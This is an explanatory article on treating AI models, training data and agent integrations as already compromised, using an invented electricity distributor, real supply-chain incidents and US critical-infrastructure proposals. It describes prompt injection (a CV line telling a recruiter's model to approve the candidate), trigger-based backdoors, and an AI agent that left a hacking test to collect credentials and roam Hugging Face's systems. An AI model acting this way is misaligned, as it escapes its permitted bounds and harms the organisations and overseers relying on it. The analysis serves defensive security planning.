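# Assume-compromise security for AI models, training data and integration layers treated as critical infrastructure

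## What does it mean to assume that an AI system is already compromised?

Assuming compromise means designing and operating a system as though an attacker already controls part of it. The idea comes from network security, where its older name is "assume breach". Applied to artificial intelligence, it also covers the data a model learns from, the systems that train it, the trained model itself, and the software that connects the model to an organisation's mail, files and records. An organisation that adopts the assumption still tries to keep attackers out, but also prepares for the possibility that one has already got in undetected.

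Designers apply the principle by asking, for every component, what an attacker who controlled it could reach, how anyone would notice, and how the organisation would restore the system.

Reach means everything an attacker could read, change or trigger from one compromised component. Restoring means returning to a known-good state, a saved version of data, model and configuration that there is reason to believe predates the compromise. The main difficulty is establishing that it does, since a backup from March is no help against an intruder who arrived in February. According to NIST's *SP 800-160, Vol. 2, Rev. 1*, the US standards agency's guide to building systems that survive attack, an intruder can go undetected for months or years, and in the worst case forever. NIST therefore distinguishes measures that do not depend on detection, such as dividing a system into segments or rebuilding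 services at intervals in case someone has corrupted them. Where an intruder might never be noticed, a small reach is the main protection left.

The assumption has a limit, because no design helps if an attacker controls everything. Some parts of a system must remain uncompromised for the other protections to hold, and these parts make up its trusted base. In practice, a designer assumes that one component, or a plausible group of them, is compromised and asks whether the remaining protections still hold.

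### The example distributor

The example distributor is a regional electricity company, invented along with its figures to make the question easier to answer. It runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. This model has 70 billion of them, which at two bytes each make a file of about 140 gigabytes.

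Every week the distributor fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further, on 40,000 of its own maintenance reports. Contractors write 2,000 of these, or 5 per cent. The model drives an agent, a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or changing records. The agent reads incoming mail and a store of 1.2 million files, and it can open and close work orders. Its tools don't operate the grid, but they determine where repair crews go. If the agent closes a work order too early, a damaged line stays unrepaired while the records show it as repaired.

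*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers power systems among other fields, describes the loop that most agents run, in which they observe, reason, act, update their memory and start again. It points out that errors can build up from one cycle to the next and that some actions have irreversible effects. Both problems are smaller for a chatbot that gives one wrong answer to one reader.

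### From "assume breach" to zero trust

Older corporate networks relied on a guarded perimeter. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, compares this to an airport where everyone is screened at one checkpoint, and past it passengers, crew and employees mix freely and are trusted equally. An attacker who gets past a network's perimeter can likewise move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

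Doubts about relying on a network perimeter date back at least to 2004, when the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case for "de-perimeterisation". John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. In 2012 Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in", a remark that O'Reilly's *Assume breach* treats as the core of the approach. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) describes how the company's own team of attackers simulated real breaches to test whether its defenders noticed and how they responded. Microsoft (2016) invited customers to consider moving resources from preventing attacks towards detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets.

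Zero trust is a security architecture based on the assume-breach premise. It checks each access request on identity, context and need, and does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. In the scheme that Rose and colleagues describe, when a person or program requests a resource, a decision point evaluates the requester's identity, the condition of the device, and circumstances such as the time and recent behaviour. An enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. Permission to use one resource does not extend to others. This is like moving an airport's checkpoints from the terminal entrance to the individual gates, which shrinks the area in which everyone is treated as trusted.

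The most detailed American instructions for building such a system date from January 2026. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists "assume breach" as one of three guiding principles, next to "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly". It defines the principle as operating and defending resources on the assumption that an adversary is already present in the environment. In practice, this means denying access by default and continuously logging configuration changes, access and traffic. The three guidelines that accompany the primer cover 91 of the 152 activities in the Pentagon's zero-trust strategy. NSA may cover the rest, which are more advanced, in later guidelines. All of this guidance is voluntary, and it fits office IT best, so it is less useful to electricity companies and others that depend on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical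 machinery. As of January 2026, future updates might extend the guidance to that equipment.

The phrase "assume compromise" is used in a neighbouring discipline, cyber resilience engineering. CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems* describes it as a fundamental assumption of that field that a skilled and determined adversary will get in, however good the design and the parts. "Compromise" also fits AI better than "breach", because someone can put a false sentence into a contractor's report without breaching the distributor's network.

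### A valid login and a corrupted component

Zero trust deals well with an intruder on the network. If a thief steals a meter reader's laptop and password and tries to open the payroll, the enforcement point blocks the request because the account isn't allowed to open it. The protection is weaker when the attacker requests something the account is allowed to use. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still get into the employee database. Unusual behaviour might reveal the attacker if the system keeps a history to compare it with. If the system evaluates each request alone, an attack that stays within the user's allowed role can pass undetected, as SecurityWeek observed in its account of the NIST scheme.

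A corrupted AI component is a harder case because nobody has stolen anything. The distributor's agent logs in with its own credentials from a healthy machine and makes the kind of request it makes all day. Every identity check correctly passes because the request does come from the agent, but the request itself is faulty.

One way to compromise an AI system is prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text in its input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The article contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by enforcing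 the database's boundary between commands and data, but a language model has no such boundary because it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He argues that designers can reduce the risk but probably never remove it, and that they should judge the possible harm as if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

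That last rule restates the reach question. For the distributor, it implies that anyone who can email the company might be able to open and close its work orders.

The other way is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The agent might handle most work orders properly but close any that mention one particular substation. The incoming mail can be harmless, since the corruption is in the model's weights.

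Rose and colleagues foresaw part of the problem in 2020. They warned that an attacker could trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, and noted that agents may face weaker authentication requirements than people do. Strengthening those requirements is worthwhile, but it stops only impersonation. Zero trust still provides substantial protection against a misdirected agent because it blocks everything outside the agent's job, including access to the payroll. For actions within that job, the distributor needs a safeguard that does not depend on who is making the request.

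The system that manages access is always part of the trusted base. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls the component that configures access can grant entry to anything, and they add that organisations have begun to let AI agents help administer it. A company that does so adds an agent to its trusted base that can be tricked into misusing its authority.

### What each component can lose

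Security engineers sort harm into three types: loss of confidentiality, when the wrong people can read something; loss of integrity, when someone has altered it without permission; and loss of availability, when it is not there when the organisation needs it. These types apply to AI once the system is divided into four components.

Training data is the material a model learns from. The training pipeline is the code, machines, accounts and steps that turn data into a trained or fine-tuned model. The weights are the pipeline's output. The integration layer is everything that connects the model to other systems: document retrieval, connectors, tools, agent software and the credentials they hold.

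| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders read the maintenance reports | Someone plants or alters reports so that the model learns what the attacker wishes | The company cannot retrain, or cannot rebuild an earlier model from the same material |
| Training pipeline | Outsiders learn the code, settings and passwords, and with them where to tamper | Someone changes a step, and sound data yields a corrupted model | Weekly fine-tuning stops and nobody can build a replacement |
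| Weights | Whoever copies them has the model | Whoever alters them changes its behaviour, perhaps only on a trigger | The agent has no model to run on |
| Integration layer | Mail, files and credentials leak | The agent carries out an outsider's wishes | Staff go back to handling work orders by hand |

The boxes overlap more than a table suggests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, lists several ways to extract training data from a finished model, even one that no longer has access to the original files. A thief with the weights may therefore have some of the reports too. For the distributor, those reports are the main secret in the weights file because the model it started from is public, whereas a laboratory that keeps its weights private stands to lose the model itself.

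AI differs most from ordinary software on integrity. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes model poisoning, in which someone modifies the model directly. This can degrade its overall performance, bias it on selected subjects or install a backdoor, and the complexity of models makes such changes hard to detect before testing. A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. NIST warns that in conventional software, an attacker who controls the build tools can insert malicious code without touching the source code that programmers review. Similarly, the distributor could read all 40,000 reports, find nothing wrong, and still train a corrupted model if an attacker controlled the training pipeline.

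Provenance and attestations help to reduce such doubts. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. An attestation is a signed statement by a person, a build system or a chip about what was run or produced. Like a valid login, neither rules out compromise, and poisoned data can have a valid signature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a digital fingerprint shows that a dataset is the one its publisher released, but doesn't reveal changes made before release.

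The 2,000 contractor reports illustrate the design question. If an attacker took over a contractor's account in March and the distributor found out in September, the attacker could have used doctored reports to influence the model's weights and, through them, the work orders. Routine tests may have shown nothing, since a model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger appears. About 26 weekly fine-tunings would have taken place between the takeover and its discovery. Restoring the weights from early March would not be enough, because the doctored reports would still be in the collection used for the next week's fine-tuning.

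### Two senses of "critical infrastructure"

People who call AI critical infrastructure may mean a legal status or an engineering standard. A government gives the legal status by designating a sector, a company or a system, and duties or support may follow. The tests for designation differ between countries. An organisation chooses the engineering standard itself because it considers a failure of the system unacceptable.

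The second sense needs no official decision. NIST has a similar term, "high-value asset", for information or a system so critical that its loss or corruption would seriously impair an organisation's work. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a standard of this sort for agents in engineering. They measure an agent's trustworthiness by how well it can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble, including deliberate manipulation, while staying within acceptable operating limits. NIST uses the same four verbs to define cyber resilience.

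A system can be critical infrastructure in one sense but not the other. A government might designate the distributor's grid as critical infrastructure and still regard the work-order agent as office software, though crews act on its records every day. A company that no government has designated can still hold its own model to the stricter standard. The distributor can settle the engineering question now by asking what would happen if the agent closed the wrong work order during a storm.

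## Why plan for a compromise that may not have happened?

As far as the example distributor knows, nobody has broken into its AI system. Planning for an intruder anyway takes money and staff time. The case for doing so rests partly on attacks on other organisations and partly on an argument about probability. Between August 2025 and July 2026, attackers hit several kinds of component that the distributor depends on. The victims and their investigators published much about what the attackers reached, how long the attacks went unnoticed and what the response was.

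### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public hub where developers publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets, collected several of the company's credentials and moved through several internal clusters, or groups of machines, over a weekend. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the technical timeline the company published later that month. Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, made between 9 and 13 July. The agent was taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill, and the engineers believe it was looking for the answers. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that appear to belong to that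 test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the episode as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agent spent the first two outside Hugging Face and only about two and a half inside its infrastructure. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected its wording on this.

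Hugging Face credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with flagging the intrusion, but the flag could have come sooner. Several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them in time. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes the attacking agent's early probes as individually too weak to trigger an escalation.

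OpenAI took longer still to work out what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly disclosed attack had affected it. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own agent was the attacker, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agent out. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the same company report, dates the behaviour to more than two months before the intrusion.

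Hugging Face's defences were only part of the reason the damage was small. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote the timeline, who said the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. The agent also gained permission to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. An intruder that wanted to cause harm could have used the same access to do more damage.

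In response, Hugging Face closed the paths the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. It checked its published software against the expected digital fingerprints and found no tampering. It changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

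The investigators wanted AI models to help read the attack log, but the commercial models they tried first unexpectedly refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. The distributor already runs an open-weight model, but if the attacker has tampered with it, the distributor would need a second one to read the evidence.

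### Stolen credentials at LiteLLM and Drift

LiteLLM is a program that passes an application's requests to models from many companies. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports that it was downloaded 95 million times in a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry from which programmers install software. The added code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

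Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC in *Security Townhall Updates*. NHS Digital, in an alert to Britain's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, which makes it about three hours. The longer figure fits the other evidence better. Integrity360, a security firm, dates the discovery to 11:48, about half an hour after a 40-minute window would have closed. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to consider themselves possibly affected.

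Luck played a part in the discovery. According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malicious code made it start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed, and researchers looked for the cause. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for days. Integrity360 reports that the attackers also fought the disclosure by flooding the public discussion with spam and using hijacked maintainer accounts to close it.

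Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that the damage spread because every step of their build process shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. The compromised tool, a security scanner, could therefore read secrets that only other steps needed.

LiteLLM replaced all the affected keys and those near them, paused releases and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It also compared its earlier releases with their source code and gave users a list of versions they could safely return to. On 30 March it published a clean release from a rebuilt pipeline with separate environments. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not exposed, because that image fixes the exact version of each package it uses.

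The Drift theft of August 2025 lasted much longer. Drift is a marketing chat agent that held tokens, credentials that let one program use another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, from 8 August until at least 18 August. SC Media puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had been in the development platform of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, about five months after the intruders first got in.

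A customer had little chance of spotting this alone, since the tokens were valid and the requests came from an application it had approved. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, about the theft on 23 August, CyberInsider reports. By then the intruders had spent nearly a week in Cloudflare's Salesforce records, according to Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce*. Cloudflare searched the stolen data for secrets and found 104 of its own access tokens. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them but replaced them all. The attack did not reach Cloudflare's own services.

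Salesloft initially underestimated the damage, indicating that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and they told every Drift customer to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. This was an emergency use of assume compromise, since customers were to act before anyone had proved misuse in their own case. The email tokens' limited reach also helped, because they opened only accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company.

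### Malware in a model repository

In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated a privacy tool from OpenAI. A script in the repository installed malware that stole information from any Windows machine that ran it. If an examination confirms that the malware ran, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends restoring the machine from a known-good image and then watching for logins with stolen credentials. It adds that AI teams often install models and packages without the checks their companies apply to other software.

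This matters to the distributor because its own model came from a public download. If an employee downloaded a lookalike model, an attacker could steal the credentials on the employee's machine before anyone used the model.

### How small risks add up

The distributor depends on many suppliers: the developer of its model, the hub it downloads from, the makers of its connectors, the authors of the packages its pipeline installs. Suppose there are 20, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a compromise in any year. The 2 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that all 20 get through the year is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

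1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent.

Real suppliers don't fail independently. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) connects the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, the scanner in LiteLLM's build process. The campaign then spread to packages on npm, another public registry, and to a tool from the security company Checkmarx. It hit LiteLLM on 24 March and the telnyx package on 27 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the LiteLLM and telnyx releases to a credential exposed through Trivy. A company that used all these products had several suppliers compromised in nine days, with a common cause.

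The table shows how the 33 per cent changes under other assumptions. In the fourth row, each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of a compromise of its own, and there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that compromises them all.

| Assumption about the 20 suppliers | At least one compromised in a year | All 20 compromised in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5% each | 10% | Practically zero |
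| Independent, 2% each | 33% | Practically zero |
| Independent, 5% each | 64% | Practically zero |
| 1% each separately, plus a 1% event that hits all | 19% | 1% |
| Only a shared event, 2% | 2% | 2% |

Correlation makes a bad year less likely and much worse.

The average number of compromised suppliers is about 0.4 a year whether the 2 per cent comes from separate failures or a shared one, but a shared failure compromises suppliers at the same time. A company with a second supplier in reserve can cope with losing the first, but not with losing both at once.

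The estimate depends more on the unknown rates than on the correlation. Raising the guessed rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent raises the estimate from 10 to 64 per cent, so no decision should depend on its being exactly 33 per cent. A supplier's compromise also doesn't always reach its customers. If the distributor installed the newest LiteLLM once a week at a random hour, its chance of installing it during a three-hour window would be 3 in 168, or just under 2 per cent. Drift's customers had no such protection, because their tokens worked at any hour.

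Imperfect detection adds to the risk. With an average of 0.4 compromises a year, each unnoticed for three months, the distributor would have an undetected compromise among its suppliers about 10 per cent of the time. If each lasted only two and a half days, as at Hugging Face, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent. A backdoor in the weights could last far longer than three months. Even at 10 per cent, the assumption of compromise would be false on most days, but a design should still allow for compromise if it is likely enough and hard enough to rule out.

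Fast attackers leave little time to react once someone notices them. On Saturday 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face campaign, the agent carried out 7,677 actions, according to noze's timeline, an average of about one every 11 seconds. A person on call cannot revoke credentials at that pace, so limits on what each credential can access must already be in place. Forlini reports that most of the agent's attempts failed, and it got through by making a great many, so such limits can help a lot.

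Finally, widely shared components make an attack more rewarding. One theft from Drift gave attackers access to the records of hundreds of companies. Shared models have a similar effect, because an attacker can download the open-weight model that the distributor started from and test malicious emails on it in private. The fine-tuned version will behave somewhat differently, but the distributor never sees the failed attempts.

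### The record is still thin

A sceptic can fairly answer that a handful of incidents in a year is not many, given how many organisations now use AI. They are also the well-documented cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Several of the firms that described them, including Trend Micro, NetSPI and Integrity360, sell security products or services. Security vendors also run many of the surveys of AI breaches. They gain from alarming results, and companies that have had a breach may be more likely to respond.

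Investigators did not report that anyone had altered a model's weights or poisoned its training data in any of these incidents. The attackers took credentials and files or planted ordinary malware. The record therefore supports assuming compromise much better for training pipelines and integration layers than for data and weights, where the case still relies on laboratory poisoning experiments.

Defenders of the assumption sometimes point out that undetected breaches never enter the record, but this would be true at any rate of breaches, so it can't show that the rate is high. A better argument is that the attackers used ordinary weaknesses in ordinary software, which makes up much of the distributor's AI system. The long history of attacks on software suppliers is therefore relevant to that system, even if the history of attacks on AI is short. A cheap precaution can also be worth taking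 even if breaches are rare, so the dispute becomes one about cost.

### Can the assumption justify any budget?

As a design rule, assuming compromise leads to claims that tests can refute. For example, the distributor can give a tester the agent's credentials and see whether they open the payroll. If they do, the distributor's claim about what the agent can reach was wrong. "We have been compromised" is harder to defend as a statement of fact. If finding an intruder confirms it and finding none only means that the intruder is well hidden, then no evidence can count against it, and a security department could use it to defend any expense.

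Even if planners assume that a compromise is certain, the size of the possible loss limits how much it is sensible to spend on security. Suppose a hijacked agent would cost the distributor $1 million in misdirected crews and longer outages. Giving the agent separate credentials for reading mail and for closing work orders would cost $30,000 a year and reduce that loss to $200,000. The measure saves $800,000 per compromise, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of one is above 3.75 per cent ($30,000 divided by $800,000). A further measure that cost $400,000 a year and reduced the remaining loss to $100,000 would lose money even if a compromise were certain every year.

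Part of the objection still holds. The distributor must compare the 3.75 per cent with an estimate of its own risk, and the available estimates are poor. Some losses are also hard to price, such as an injury from a line that the records wrongly show as repaired, and these renew the pressure to spend without limit. It is sensible to start with measures that would be worth their cost across most of the plausible range of risk, and to argue about the expensive ones separately.

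### Something has to be trusted

If every component might be compromised, the component that enforces the limits might be too. The assumption is therefore useful only if the designer names the components in the trusted base.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) does this explicitly. It specifies a checking system that sits between an agent and its tools. The system intercepts each action before it runs and compares it with fixed rules and with what the agent has read and done so far in the session. It can allow the action, block it, change it, hold it until more is known, or refer it to a person. If the distributor's agent read an outside email and then tried to close a work order without a crew's report, the system could hold the request. The table lists what Errico trusts, with the distributor's equivalents.

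| Status in AARM | Parts of the system | The distributor's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The checking system; cryptography and keys; the rules and the process for writing them; operating system, network and hardware | The checkpoint in front of the work-order system, its rules and the servers it runs on |
| Partly trusted | The tools' own code; the people who approve actions | The work-order software; the supervisor on duty |
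| Untrusted | The model and its outputs; the agent software around it; user input; tool outputs and retrieved data; outside documents; the agent's memory | The fine-tuned model, incoming mail and the 1.2 million files |

The model is listed as untrusted whatever the reason for its behaviour, so an order from a backdoored model would go through the same check as one caused by a malicious email. Errico leaves poisoning and weight tampering themselves to other protections. He also concedes that compromising the checking system would undermine all of its guarantees, and writes that its trusted parts must be "secured as critical infrastructure". He uses the term in its engineering sense, for parts of the system that most users would never see.

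The incidents give reason to doubt that everything on this list can be relied on. At Hugging Face, the agent gained control of machines and moved into the internal network, both of which AARM trusts. LiteLLM is a gateway that an organisation's model requests pass through, and the attackers reached it through a security scanner. Security products also come from suppliers. AARM is so far only a specification, so it is not yet clear how good any actual checking system would be.

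Still, a small trusted base is better than a large one. Suppose the distributor's checkpoint depends on 3 of its 20 suppliers, and each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one of the three is compromised is then 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6 per cent, against 33 per cent for all 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the checkpoint stops whatever comes through the other 17, and because attackers who know about the checkpoint will concentrate on the three. But the distributor can examine 3 suppliers far more closely than 20, and it can keep its saved copies where none of the three can alter them.

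### Limited reach, recovery and prevention

The argument gives the distributor good reason to limit what each component can reach and to prepare for recovery. It doesn't show that an intruder is present or justify spending less on keeping intruders out. If better vetting halved each supplier's risk to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one compromise among 20 independent suppliers would fall from 33 to 18 per cent. At LiteLLM, fixed package versions kept some customers out of the incident entirely, which is better than recovering from it.

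Recovery also depends on prevention in a more direct way. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and closed the paths the agent had used to get in. If it had only rebuilt the machines, the next intruder could have entered the same way.

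## Should AI be designated critical infrastructure, and what would change?

The example distributor can decide how strictly to protect its agent, but only a government can designate AI as critical infrastructure. In the United States, that decision starts from the definition in Section 5195c of Title 42 of the US Code. It covers systems and assets, "physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the nation's security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

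The words "physical or virtual" mean that software and model weights can qualify. In practice, the government works from a list of 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology. An April 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, sets out the list and assigns each sector a lead agency.

In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber-defence agency, proposed a test for adding a sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), a paper from a nonprofit that wants AI on the list, gives its four parts:

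1. The sector is a coherent group, whose assets, systems or networks perform shared functions for government, society or the economy.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing regulation, policies and governance structures do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would gain meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

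CISA meant the test to support a decision, and the president still makes it.

### Two proposals for a seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a sector with four components: the development of models, including their weights; the data centres and hardware that run them; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the platforms that deliver models to users. An organisation would belong to the sector if its main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The paper recommends a lead agency specific to AI. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026), the group wants CISA in that role. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the paper, told CyberScoop that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries.

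Two months earlier, *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, had made a narrower proposal to add only large AI data centres to the list.

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026 | American Security Project, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What would join the list | Models, data centres, AI chips and delivery platforms | AI data centres |
| Boundary | The organisation's main purpose is AI | The size threshold in a 2025 executive order on data-centre permits, which starts above 100 megawatts of new load |
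| Lead agency | CISA | CISA |
| Legal route | A national security memorandum | An amendment to NSM-22, or a replacement for it |
| Security baselines | Data-centre guidance from CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then enforceable standards for all the AI infrastructure | Minimum standards from CISA and NIST that vary with a site's size, its workload and the power and water it shares |

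The American Security Project wants computing to continue through power cuts, drone strikes and cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation shares that concern and also wants to protect model weights from theft and training data from poisoning.

Neither proposal would cover the example distributor's own AI system. The company, which already belongs to the energy sector, mainly delivers electricity, and its weekly fine-tuning needs far less than 100 megawatts.

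### How AI fares on the test

The American Security Project's sector is fairly easy to map, because a data centre has an address and an electricity meter, so it meets the first part of the test. The wider sector is harder to defend as one coherent set, because a cloud company may rent out the same building for AI and for ordinary websites. Americans for Responsible Innovation also counts outside infrastructure as part of the sector if it is purpose-built for AI, such as the fibre that connects AI data centres or the generators on their sites. Two agencies could then reasonably claim the same generator. Flynn (2026), who testified to the Senate for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 technology companies, divides the field differently, into five layers, two of which are data and applications.

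On the second part, debilitating effects, there is better evidence that AI is widely used than that its users depend on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The American Security Project counts more than 440 public-sector uses in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. Neither number shows what would happen if the systems stopped. The distributor's staff would go back to handling work orders by hand, and many federal offices could presumably do something similar.

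A better argument for designation is that a handful of companies supply the models everyone else builds on, so one fault can turn up in many places at once. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Data centres are also physical targets. The American Security Project describes the Iranian drone strikes of 1 March 2026 on three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. None of these events debilitated the United States, but the statutory definition depends only on what would happen if a system failed.

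The statute's wording fits some of these dangers better than others. "Incapacity or destruction" describes a loss of availability, but when a thief copies a laboratory's weights, the original still works, and a model with a backdoor keeps running and appears normal. A lawyer could argue that a corrupted model is incapacitated for its purpose, or that a rival state with stolen weights threatens national security, but both arguments stretch the text. This is awkward for the wider proposal, which relies on theft and poisoning to show that AI's risks are unlike those of any other sector. The danger that best fits the definition is a data centre without power, which is hardly unique to AI.

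Past refusals show how officials judge the third part, the gap in governance. CISA had proposed space systems and the bioeconomy as sectors, but the 2024 memorandum included neither. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The group responds that AI's threats have no parallel elsewhere and that no existing authority governs them on the necessary scale.

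The answer works reasonably well against the bioeconomy precedent but less well against the space precedent. This is because the group argues that AI is important because it is interwoven with every other sector, and the officials said something similar about space.

The American Security Project describes a smaller gap that is easier to demonstrate, and it is more a lack of coordination than a lack of rules. Data centres already fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, so nobody is clearly in charge when someone attacks one. Federal security requirements for cloud services apply to systems the government itself uses, while private companies own some 70 to 77 per cent of critical infrastructure.

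AI does best on the fourth part. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their own models, but that protection doesn't extend beyond the company. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An agency with a standing channel to every large developer might shorten these delays.

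Still, an industry can coordinate without being designated critical infrastructure. Space is not a designated sector, but Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center has run a watch centre in Colorado since 2023, which gathers threat data from members, partners and public sources.

### What a designation brings

Designation would most immediately give AI a responsible agency, which would map the sector's assets and dependencies, bring companies and officials together, and identify the few companies whose failure would do the most damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the risks to AI and share those estimates with companies where the law allows. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that a designated industry can get government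 help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient.

Designation alone does not oblige any company to secure anything. The American Security Project writes that lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements, but an agency can bind private companies only if another law gives it the power. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to accept this, since it separately asks Congress to empower the executive to set baselines.

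The mandatory cybersecurity standards for the American high-voltage grid rest on a 2005 energy law and would exist even if electricity had never been designated critical infrastructure. Water utilities are also designated, but the American Security Project reports that most of those serving large clusters of data centres have minimal IT staff and outdated control systems.

Incident reporting is a partial exception. Both groups want AI companies to come under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. To have a duty to report under the Act, a company must belong to a critical infrastructure sector and meet criteria that CISA sets by rule. In June 2026 the American Security Project still described the reporting requirements as forthcoming. A duty to report also doesn't help with intrusions that the company hasn't noticed.

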